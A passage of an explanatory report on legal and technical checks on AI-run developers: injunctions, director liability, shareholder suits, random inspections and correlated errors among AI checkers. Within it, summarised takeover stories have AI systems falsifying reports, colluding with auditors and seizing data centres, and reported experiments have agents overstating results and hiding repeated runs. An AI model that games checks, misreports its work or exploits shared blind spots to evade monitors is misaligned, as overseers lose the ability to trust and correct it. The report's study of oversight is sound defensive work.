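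As of 13 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling in the case and no response from any defendant. One likely defence is that legislators should decide whether to freeze an entire industry. California judges can decline a case under this law if it would require them to settle complex economic policy, and this one arguably would.

### What a plaintiff must show

An *injunction* is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days, a preliminary injunction that lasts until the trial ends, or a permanent injunction after the plaintiff wins. A company or executive that disobeys is in contempt of court and can be fined, and an executive can also be jailed.

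For a fast-moving danger, the preliminary injunction matters most, because a trial may be years away. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, sets out what a plaintiff in federal court must establish:

1. The plaintiff is likely to win the case.
2. Without the order, the plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not put right later.
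3. The balance of hardship between the two sides favours the plaintiff.
4. The order is in the public interest.

Federal courts in California also use a sliding scale, so a stronger showing on one point can make up for a weaker one on another. But the plaintiff must at least show a fair chance of winning or raise legal questions serious enough to need a trial. The nonprofits sued in state court, where judges similarly weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime.

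An official could sensibly halt a company over a 1% chance of a $500 billion disaster, but a judge could not halt it over a 1% chance that the plaintiff will win. In estimating the plaintiff's chances, the judge must also consider whether the law forbids the company's conduct, so a plaintiff who proved the conduct was dangerous but had no law to rely on would lose.

Judges can act quickly when the request is narrow. In April a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former partner would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that at an emergency hearing the following Monday, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing in May. He also gave the company until 17 April, eight days after she sued, to hand over the chat logs. OpenAI had already suspended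 the account, so obeying cost it almost nothing, whereas an order to stop developing frontier models could cost each company billions of dollars.

The Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued OpenAI in June under the state's consumer protection law. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 28 September the state asked for a temporary injunction against building new models without independent safeguards. Florida's lawyers used executives' public support for slowing down against them, writing, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." OpenAI replied that it had paused training its most capable models and would resume only with additional safeguards, but no court had ordered it to do either.

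That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The two sides first disputed which court should hear the case, and a federal judge sent it back to state court only in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). In October eight more states sued OpenAI, asking a court to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. No developer can guarantee that yet, so the condition might amount to a ban.

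Plaintiffs can also use the courts to challenge efforts to slow AI development. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes customers' claim that the companies broke competition law by agreeing to do so. If the claim succeeded, a judge might forbid a coordinated pause.

### What Musk's lawsuit won and what it revealed

Musk sued OpenAI in federal court in August 2024. That November he asked for a preliminary injunction to block several things, including OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025. One of his claims was that OpenAI had told investors not to fund competitors such as his own company, xAI. The judge gave little weight to the three news articles his lawyers offered as evidence, and xAI admitted that it could not produce a sworn statement from any investor.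 She also doubted that xAI had suffered irreparable harm, since it had raised more than $11 billion.

The judge offered a faster trial on the main claims, but jury selection didn't begin until 27 April 2026, nearly fourteen months later. By then Musk wanted any damages to go to OpenAI's charity and Altman to be removed from its board. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) puts the claim at $150 billion. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so he won neither the money nor Altman's removal. The verdict didn't settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The judge had kept testimony about the risk of human extinction out of the trial because it was outside the scope of the case.

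The lawsuit was much more successful as an investigation. Before an American civil trial, each side can demand the other's relevant documents and question witnesses under oath, a process called *discovery*. This process let the public read Sutskever's testimony and Murati's messages about the events of 2023. A plaintiff can therefore lose and still expose a great deal. But the evidence came out two years or more after the events, and only because somebody had a grievance and enough money for a long lawsuit.

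Other large cases have taken longer. The FTC's attempt to break up Meta lasted almost five years before the FTC lost.

### The duty of oversight

Lawsuits like Musk's and the nonprofits' mainly challenge what a company does, but shareholders can also sue over how its directors supervised it. Most frontier developers are Delaware companies, and Delaware's rules on directors' supervision come from a line of cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* traces these cases and applies them to self-improving AI.

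Under *Caremark*, directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings serious risks to the board's attention. They can fail by having no such system or by consciously ignoring its warnings (called "red flags"). In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court made clear that directors are liable for either failure only if they acted in bad faith, meaning that they knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness is not enough for liability, and most company charters protect directors from paying damages for it.

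Successful cases tend to involve physical danger or ignored warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders of an ice cream maker could sue after a deadly listeria outbreak because the board had no process for hearing about food safety. Boeing's shareholders made a similar case in 2021 over the safety of its aircraft. At the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen, the board had received years of warnings about an illegal repackaging business, which cost the company $885 million in penalties. The courts dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, whose software updates hackers had used to enter thousands of customers' networks. The shareholders had not shown bad faith, and judges are reluctant to punish directors for misjudging an ordinary business risk.

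*The Ungovernable Machine* argues that boards already face legal risk if their companies use AI systems that make lasting changes to how they improve themselves, get better at doing so, and need little human approval. It would fault boards for choices such as switching off permanent logs to improve performance or letting models deploy their own code without a second approval. In its view, directors don't need to understand the code, but they should require managers to keep records that someone can reconstruct, and to report on them.

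The essay concedes that no court has yet treated the safety of self-improving AI as critical to a developer, as food safety is to an ice cream maker, and that nobody has brought such a case. California's SB 53 could help a plaintiff because it makes some AI safety work a legal obligation, and Delaware directors have much less freedom to ignore legal obligations than business risks. But a breach of SB 53 would not by itself prove bad faith.

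In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge ruled that executives owe a similar duty within their own areas. A chief technology officer who learned that a system was erasing its logs and didn't tell the board could be personally liable. The executives' duty may be more useful than the directors' duty, because executives are more likely to see the warning.

### When directors can rely on reports that AI prepared

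Directors can't check everything themselves, and Delaware law doesn't require them to. Section 141(e) of the state's corporation law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees and board committees. It also protects directors who rely in good faith on outside experts, if the company chose them with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the experts' competence.

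The legislature wrote this rule for human advisers, and whether a model can count as an expert is unsettled. The question may rarely arise. If AI agents draft a safety report and the head of safety signs it, the report comes from an officer, and the statute protects directors who believe it, as it would with any other officer's report.

The protection has limits. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the Delaware Supreme Court listed ways for a plaintiff to overcome it where directors had used an expert. The plaintiff can show, for example, that they did not really rely on the advice, did not rely on it in good faith, or were at fault for a careless choice of expert. The plaintiff can also show that the problem was so obvious that failing to consider it was grossly negligent whatever the expert said. Here is how these rules would probably apply to a board that receives safety reports written by the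 company's own AI:

| Situation | Likely position of the directors |
|---|---|
| An officer signs the reports, and nothing suggests that they are wrong | Protected |
| An outside evaluator warns of missing logs; directors ask the staff, who repeat the models' explanation | Probably safe from damages, because they responded, if poorly |
| Similar warnings arrive for a year, and the board never discusses them | Exposed, if a plaintiff can show that they knew |
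| A lawyer tells directors that the agents can alter the records behind the reports, and they change nothing | Seriously exposed |
| The board has no arrangement for hearing about the risks of its AI | Exposed |

Delaware law therefore excuses directors more fully the more completely the AI has deceived them. That is fair to the directors, who would have done nothing dishonest, but it makes the threat of liability a poor defence against a model that writes convincing reports. The threat works better earlier, while someone at the company can still warn the board in writing. Once directors have been warned that the agents control the evidence, they will find it much harder to defend continuing to accept the agents' reports. An evaluator or employee with such a concern would do well to address it to the board by name.

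The law might push directors to depend on AI more. *The Ungovernable Machine* describes an argument by the legal scholars Helleringer and Möslein that a board may one day count as poorly informed if it decides without using available AI tools. No court has adopted this idea. If one did, a cautious board could meet the standard by using another developer's model.

### What shareholders can obtain

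Anthropic's new shareholders can't outvote the founders, but they can go to court. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets a shareholder inspect certain company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating mismanagement. The shareholder needs a credible basis for suspicion, which can fall well short of proof. If the company refuses, a judge can order it to open the records.

Since amendments in 2025, the records a shareholder can obtain have mostly been formal ones, such as minutes, annual accounts and materials given to directors. A judge can order more only in limited circumstances, for instance if the company kept no minutes or the shareholder proves a compelling need. The shareholder usually couldn't get private messages like those that started the 2023 revolt at OpenAI. At an AI-run developer, the shareholder would receive the same AI-written reports that had reassured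 the board, but could at least see from the minutes whether any director had questioned them.

A shareholder with enough evidence can bring a *derivative suit*, a claim on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors or officers. Any money recovered goes to the company. Since the board normally decides whether the company sues, the shareholder must either ask it to sue or plead specific facts showing that at least half the directors (four of the seven on Anthropic's full board) could not judge the matter impartially. The shareholder generally gets discovery only if the case survives the company's motion to dismiss, so lawyers use the inspection right first.

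Shareholders of a public benefit corporation can also bring a derivative suit to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against the public purpose. They must hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million is about 24,000 shares, which a pension fund or a few wealthy critics could easily buy. OpenAI is not listed, and 2% of it was worth about $17 billion at its March valuation, so very few of its owners could sue alone.

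The low threshold at Anthropic is valuable, but directors can easily satisfy the duty behind it. They meet it if their decision was informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgement could have approved it. Even a successful suit might not stop the conduct it challenges, because derivative suits mostly end in payments, often from insurers, and sometimes in changes to how the board works. A better reporting system is worth having, but shareholders usually win one only after the harm has happened.

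### A court's powers over an AI-run developer

A court can force people inside and outside the company to answer questions more thoroughly than any other outside check can. A judge could order Anthropic to give the other side's lawyers the evidence it removed from METR's assessment, on condition that they keep it secret. The court could also require cloud suppliers to produce their bills and METR's staff to testify. If a model itself is in dispute, the court could let the plaintiff's experts test the model. Experts for each side would then argue about the results, which may be the best available way for a judge without technical training to assess the danger. Once the parties have made their arguments, the judge has to rule on the request, whereas a regulator can choose not to look into a matter.

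In a lawsuit, each side normally searches its own files. At an AI-run developer, agents would probably choose which documents were relevant, from records that other agents had kept. A judge can punish a company for destroying evidence, but first the other side has to notice that something is missing. When a plaintiff questions the company itself, the company must prepare a witness to speak for it, and that witness would prepare by reading what the agents had written. A plaintiff would do better to start with evidence from suppliers, evaluators and former employees, and then look for contradictions in the company's records.

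Carrying out an injunction raises a similar problem. An injunction normally binds the company, its officers, employees and agents (people or firms that act for it, not software), and anyone who knowingly helps them break it. A judge cannot fine or jail a model, and jailing an executive who has lost control of one would achieve nothing. In an extreme case, the judge could appoint a *receiver*, an outsider who takes legal charge of the company. The receiver would have the chief executive's authority but, at first, no better way of getting the machines turned off. A plaintiff who expected this would ask for an order that also named the companies running the data centres.

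## The argument that good results would satisfy owners and regulators

Courts, boards and investors mostly step in after something has gone wrong. If an AI-run developer earned more every quarter, passed its audits and hurt nobody, most of them would have nothing to complain about. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, imagined a whole society in this position. *Outer alignment* concerns whether the goal developers train an AI system to pursue is the one they really want. The systems in the story learn their training goal well, but that goal is to produce results that people will approve of.

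### How Christiano's story unfolds

The story begins with a boom in which AI systems run factories, write software, design robots and choose investments, partly on the basis of audits by other AI systems. At first people can follow most of this. Later, engineers can no longer say why one robot design is better than another, and investors can't judge the forecasts that guide their investments, so they judge by results. Shareholders get their payments, customers like the products, and defence planners see their cities survive in war games.

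Some of the results turn out to be false. An AI adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports an excellent quarter despite having no revenue. In one war game, drones let the enemy take a city because the drones can corrupt the communications that would have revealed the loss.

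People fix these problems fairly easily. They penalise a system whenever somebody later discovers a fraud, use satellites to verify communications, and have other systems audit the auditors. Each fix works, but it also trains the systems to make sure that nothing looks suspicious the next year either.

In a 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that a system given a low score for misbehaving may learn to behave, or it may learn to stop anyone from finding out and lowering its score. Both avoid the penalty, and he did not know which one a system would learn. He called his conclusions speculative and put the chance of such outcomes in the "tens of percent".

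In the story, the checking eventually becomes as hard to follow as the work. Automated regulators supervise automated companies under rules that people don't understand, though people can see that hardly anybody is getting hurt. People could still shut everything down, but their AI systems produce good forecasts of how far the country would then fall behind China. When the systems finally tamper with the sensors and seize the data centres, the failure "leaves no trace on any of our reports".

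This story was not Christiano's main forecast. In it, alignment is harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse than he expected. Each AI system in the story aims only to make its results look good in hindsight. If the systems instead had other goals and behaved well only to gain power later, he thought the failure would usually come somewhat earlier.

### What the auditors, regulators and investors do

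In the story, some auditors collude with the factory early on. Later, people train some AI auditors to be more sceptical. These always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in terms a person would understand, while the others always report that all is well. People can no longer tell real warnings from false ones, and they stop listening.

The financial regulators close the Ponzi scheme only after clients have lost their money. In later years, some regulations stay fixed while companies work around them, and others change to suit lobbyists who use AI. Investors buy because they are afraid of missing out, and most have little idea what they own. In an earlier essay, *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano wrote that shareholders might try to use their profits to change the world, while advisers manipulated them into believing they had succeeded.

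All three groups rely on a measure that stands in for what they want. Suppose that a measured result $M$ is the true value $G$ plus an error $e$:

$$M = G + e.$$

Anyone who picks the action with the highest $M$ will also tend to pick one with a high error $e$. The error may be small when people compare five options, but an AI system that searches through millions is much more likely to find one that scores well mainly because the measure is wrong.

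The story works only if AI runs the entire economy, since otherwise somebody outside would notice the falsification. An AI-run developer would be a single company in a world that people still largely understand, and its banks and customers would keep their own records. But it would also have less to falsify. Owners look mainly at revenue and regulators at whether anyone was harmed, and a misaligned AI could achieve good results on both without faking them. It would have more reason to distort tests of the models' aims and records of internal use, which the company produces itself.

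Some evidence suggests that models already learn to make their work look good. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from April 2026, describes one researcher's experience of giving Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 long, difficult tasks. The models often oversold unfinished work and played down problems. The post connects this to Christiano's story, but attributes the behaviour to bad habits from training, not deliberate sabotage. It gives a 70% chance that the behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, but predicts that similar behaviour will persist on tasks where even experts struggle to check the work, which include much safety research.

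### Critch's automated companies

Shortly before Christiano published his story, the AI researcher Andrew Critch posted a similar one, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Critch imagines software that can manage a company's staff. Managers use it to automate their own jobs, and companies that refuse it fall behind. The most automated companies increasingly trade with one another, in what Critch calls a "production web". Banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and auditors then learn little because there are no ordinary payments to trace.

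The "concerned and overwhelmed" directors of these companies can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Lawyers can't make a good case against the companies, because competition cases mostly depend on whether consumers are worse off, and goods are cheap and plentiful. By the time people agree that the companies are dangerous, they rely on them too heavily to shut them down.

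Critch also tells the story with different details. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, regulators require companies to report regularly and in detail on their spending, but countries with looser rules grow faster, and the stricter ones relax their rules or lose influence. Each version ends the same way because, Critch argues, competition pushes towards that outcome no matter which company or system takes each step.

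In the comments under the post, Christiano asked why shareholders do so badly when they are paying for systems meant to serve them. He argued that a company whose AI really served its owners would automate just as quickly and still give them the proceeds. He also asked why an automated chief executive on the owners' side wouldn't explain to the board what was going wrong.

Critch answered that the board would have given up those conversations. At first the automated chief executive meets the directors regularly so that they can correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to act without them. Even if it warns them that it will then serve them less well, they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but none can negotiate a halt. The chief executive keeps the directors content with each decision, given the competition they face, while the company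 drifts away from what they wanted.

Christiano considered a system that did this a central example of misalignment, so he thought the story depended on a technical failure that better training might prevent. Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted that competition alone would be enough to cause a catastrophe. He argued that governments with honest AI advisers would hear that one was approaching, and that major powers have invaded small countries for much less serious reasons. Critch was not persuaded. He estimated at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more societies would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out.

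Christiano's objection seems right about the shareholders. Competition explains why a board would cut back its meetings, but not why an AI that cared about the owners would let them lose everything. Still, Critch's account of how the board stops meeting is believable, and it doesn't require any deception.

Outsiders would also have different evidence in the two accounts. In Critch's, the chief executive warns the board, and a shareholder could later find the warning if the minutes recorded it. In Christiano's, the systems would leave only reassuring reports, which directors have a legal right to rely on in good faith.

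### The argument in general form

Applied to outside checks, both stories support the same argument:

1. A check acts only when it sees a bad result.
2. The developer's AI controls the results that the check sees, or learns to make them look good.
3. The check therefore sees no bad results, whatever the AI is doing.
4. The check never acts.

If a trustworthy AI and a misaligned one would both produce good results, those results are no evidence of which one a company has. An overseer who grows more confident in the AI with every good quarter is making a natural mistake.

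The conclusion follows if the first two steps are true, but the second depends on four further premises:

- Nobody outside has an independent measurement. In July 2026 Hugging Face did have one, because it could read its own logs.
- Nobody inspects at random. An AI that can't predict which records an inspector will ask for has to falsify all of them or risk discovery.
- Overseers have no rival AI system that they can trust to examine the evidence.
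- No insider speaks. OpenAI's directors acted in 2023 because two executives did.

The first step can also fail. OpenAI paused work on Astra because it could not rule out a dangerous ability, and investors can refuse to provide new money because they feel vaguely uneasy. A regulator could apply the same principle by requiring independent approval before a company gives its AI agents sensitive permissions. Good results would not satisfy such a rule, but it would delay a lot of harmless work, and officials would have to decide which permissions were dangerous enough to justify the delay.

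### How much random checks would help

Suppose that an AI-run developer files a report every month, and that every report hides the same problem. A regulator who only reads the reports will never find it. Now suppose that an inspector picks a fraction $s$ of the reports at random and compares them with evidence that the AI can't alter. If each comparison has a chance $d$ of exposing the problem, the chance that the inspector has found it after $n$ reports is

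$$P_n = 1 - (1 - sd)^n.$$

Suppose the inspector checks 10% of the reports and each check has an 80% chance of success. Each report then carries an 8% risk of exposure. Although the inspector averages little more than one check a year, the chance of discovery reaches 63% after one year and 95% after three.

This calculation treats every check as a fresh chance. But if the inspector relies on an AI model with the same blind spot as the developer's, it will miss the problem every time. Let $r$ be the chance that the two share the relevant blind spot. The formula becomes

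$$P_n = (1 - r)\left[1 - (1 - sd)^n\right].$$

| Reports filed | No checks | Independent checks | 50% chance of a shared blind spot | 90% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 63% | 32% | 6% |
| 24 | 0% | 86% | 43% | 9% |
| 36 | 0% | 95% | 48% | 10% |

In the last column, extra checks of the same kind bring the chance of discovery closer to 10% but can't raise it above that, however many the inspector makes. An overseer with a small budget would therefore do better to look for a different kind of evidence, such as a supplier's records or an interview, than to repeat the same check.

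Even fully independent checks may be too slow at this rate, because the chance of discovery is only 22% after three monthly reports. Inspectors could shorten the wait by checking more often, if their evidence was independent.

### AI from other developers

Overseers don't have to rely on the AI they are investigating. A regulator could have Google's model examine Anthropic's records, for example, or use several companies' models at once. Shulman made a more ambitious version of this argument in the comments on *What failure looks like*. He wrote that if people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse much of the manipulation that Christiano feared. Christiano's own median expectation in 2019 was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

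The main difficulty is that different companies' models often make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers will both accept a false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the rate is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

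If one checker missed 10% of false claims, another missed 5%, and their errors were independent, 0.5% of false claims would get past both. If the weaker checker missed every false claim that the better one missed, 5% would get past both, so using the weaker checker as well would catch no more false claims than using the better one alone.

Gorbett and colleagues measured these correlations in 15 models that anyone can download, using simple detectors that look inside a model for signs that it treats a claim as true. When they paired models from different families instead of the same one, the average correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26. In the example above, that would reduce the share of false claims that get past both checkers from 2.9% to 2.2%. In the experiment, the share fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of detector it rose slightly. Differences in the models' accuracy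 mattered more, so a regulator should probably give a checker's accuracy priority over which company made it.

Larger panels help less than one would expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of effectively independent votes is

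$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges amounted to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never all have been wrong together. Human annotators amounted to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, which is a reason to keep some people among the checkers.

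*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among those from the same developer. Shared errors may therefore become a bigger problem as models improve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different type of AI judge. An overseer may miss these errors because, as Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* puts it, "systemic failure presents as successful corroboration".

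These experiments measured ordinary mistakes, many of them on easy questions. A misaligned system trying to deceive its checkers could look for the errors they share, and would probably do better than chance. But a rival's model only has to catch one serious falsehood that somebody can then confirm, and it doesn't have to be independent in every respect to do that.

A rival's AI is also more useful against a single rogue developer than in Christiano's story, where all the most advanced systems fail together. In his 2023 talk he compared the systems to people considering a revolt, who will join only if they expect others to. While people remain firmly in control, a system that misbehaves alone should expect other systems to stop or report it. A war or a similar shock could change that expectation by making it harder for people to notice trouble and respond. The rival's model can help only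 if it has access to the right records, which today the developer can usually refuse.

### Known answers and rewards for finding faults

Overseers can also set tests whose answers they already know. An inspector might secretly plant an error in a company's logs and see whether the next AI-written report mentions it. In the contradiction test that Gorbett and colleagues propose, the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. The tester asks a model separately whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and whether it is larger. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong once, and two models that do so must share an error.

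This test works only on models that contradict themselves. It can't distinguish a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one from a model that got the answer right, because both are consistent. Developers also train their models to be consistent, so the test finds the least in the models people are most likely to use. Planted errors have a similar limitation, since people can plant only the kinds of error they understand. A misaligned model could report all of those to earn its overseers' trust and leave the rest unreported. Passing such a test still has some value, because it rules out careless reporting and makes dishonest reporting harder.

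Rewards for finding faults would give somebody a reason to investigate a company whose results looked excellent. A regulator could pay employees, outside researchers or even competing AI systems for each fault they found. But they might always claim to have found something, as the sceptical auditors do in Christiano's story. The regulator could avoid this by paying only for faults that a person can confirm, but then nobody would earn anything by reporting a fault too complicated for people to follow.

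A reader of the story asked Christiano why an inspector AI wouldn't collect a large reward by exposing the plot. He replied that if an AI could demonstrate the danger in a way people understood, people would train systems to do so. His story therefore depends on plans that don't look bad to people even after someone has pointed out every catch. He considered this one of the story's more pessimistic assumptions, because he expected AI to have time to help people solve alignment first.

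In 2026, people can still confirm many faults, as METR did when it compared Anthropic's public risk report with the private version. A regulator that offered rewards now would get reports it could check, and would learn which investigators to trust before it had to judge claims it couldn't follow.

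## Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors in AI-produced work

A reward for finding faults works only if someone doubts the report enough to look for them. Researchers use *deference* to mean accepting an AI system's result or advice without checking it independently, and *automation bias* to mean the mistakes that follow. They have mostly studied doctors, who make serious decisions about cases with known answers.

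### Doctors who received wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases for half of the physicians. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians with unaltered recommendations chose the right main diagnosis 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the others.

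The trial measured lost accuracy, not how many errors the physicians noticed, but the figures allow a rough estimate. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the second group got about 62% of the flawed cases right ($2 \times 76.1 - 90.5 = 61.7$). Physicians therefore avoided the planted error in most flawed cases, either because they recognised it or never relied on the advice. The errors still lowered their accuracy on those cases by almost 29 percentage points.

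A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy dropped from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

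Those first ten mammograms make the experiment especially relevant to outside checks, because an overseer who has read ten accurate reports has good reason to believe the eleventh. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of AI in medical consultations, similarly warns that a model's high accuracy can make people more likely to accept its errors.

Refusing AI advice altogether would also be a mistake. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a language model's help. The study used errors the model made itself rather than planted ones. Physicians resisted 92% of the wrong recommendations that came without a supporting citation, but only 35% of those that came with one.

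Citations also raised physicians' adoption of correct recommendations from 34% to 77%. But they made it harder to tell good advice from bad. Without a supporting citation, physicians accepted correct advice 26 percentage points more often than wrong advice, but with one, the difference was only 12 points. The physicians judged whether a source supported the answer, so the citations may not have caused all of this change. The result is still worrying for anyone who reads risk reports, which usually cite many tests.

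### What made people more careful

Expertise helped in several studies. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of decisions about breast imaging, the odds of automation bias were about a tenth as high among more senior trainees as among junior ones. That estimate comes from only 20 residents, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but Dratsch and colleagues found the same pattern.

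The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI as its answers become harder to check. It also reports that the AI's explanations don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. The survey of earlier research in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of whether AI code auditors defer to software tools, suggests why the results vary. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking them is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's reduces over-reliance more dependably.

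*Trusting the Tool* also distinguishes following bad advice from missing a problem because the AI didn't mention it. The experiments on doctors mainly tested whether they followed bad advice, but omissions may matter more in a company's reports. In the earlier example of the edited monitoring software, the agent's note contained no false statements for a reader to catch.

### Experts who reviewed AI-run research

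A developer's reports are more like research papers than diagnoses. In 2026, two groups tested how well experts could judge research done by AI agents.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI evaluation in which AI agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human-written paper that they had never seen. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's method first appeared to achieve 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower. The researchers lowered the figure to 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding improvements that came from chance. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

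Both agents, Fable 5 and Sol, reported better results than they had achieved. They had repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a good score. In its notes, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up. Both also described their methods as more original than they were. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by partly reconstructing the human method from memory, but didn't mention where its idea had come from.

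Reviewers who saw only the write-ups would have had trouble discovering any of this. Epoch AI's researchers could read the agents' transcripts and compare the results with a known human achievement. They also had to check every result, and Owen and Bye point out that this reduces the benefit of using AI for research.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished conference papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The original human authors then reviewed the agents' papers and clearly rejected both, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. One reviewer objected that an agent had tried a few signals, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal existed.

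These papers failed because of the agents' poor judgement and confusing prose, not because the agents tried to make weak results look strong. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the agents gave up their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. A search for signs of dishonesty would miss honest bad reasoning, so an overseer has to look for that as well as exaggeration.

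The agents also used AI reviewers. In fifteen rounds of self-review, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults the human experts later found. But it listed the worst faults among many minor complaints, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports. Kirgis and colleagues caution that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

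These two studies are encouraging about experts who have time, access to the work and their own standard of comparison, but less so about ordinary reviewers. The AI conference NeurIPS has twice had two committees assess the same papers, in 2014 and 2021. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. An official with an afternoon to read a summary is in a weaker position than either committee.

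The samples were also tiny, with one human method in Epoch AI's study and two papers in the other. In both, the authors knew they were judging AI-written work. Agents do better where success is easy to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested them on ten such failures, but warns that the results may not extend to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise.

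### Why ten reassuring papers may count for less than they seem

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute consider a developer that uses its current model to research the safety of the next one. The developer combines all the evidence into an estimate of the chance that the next model is scheming. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the current model is honest and trying to help.

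Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, have a clear test of success. Others, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one, require judgement. If people's judgement on these questions is consistently wrong, models that learn from human approval will pick up the same errors. Reviewers will also tend to miss those errors because they share the mistaken judgement.

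Human researchers make errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI's may be harder to find:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- Agents make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file `scheming_test.py` and so revealing to the model that it is being tested.
- Many agents share the same training, so they may all make the same mistake.
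- Agents produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.
- Future safety arguments may use ideas that people cannot follow.

In one example, an agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that the next model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, together they are very reassuring. But they may all depend on the same theory of how models behave, and if that theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong.

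A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let $p$ be the probability that the model is scheming before anyone does the research, and assume that an honest model passes every test. A scheming model passes each test with probability $f$ if the shared theory is right. With probability $w$ the theory is wrong, and then a scheming model passes them all. After $n$ favourable papers, the odds of scheming (its probability divided by the probability of honesty) are

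$$\frac{p}{1-p}\left[w + (1-w)f^n\right].$$

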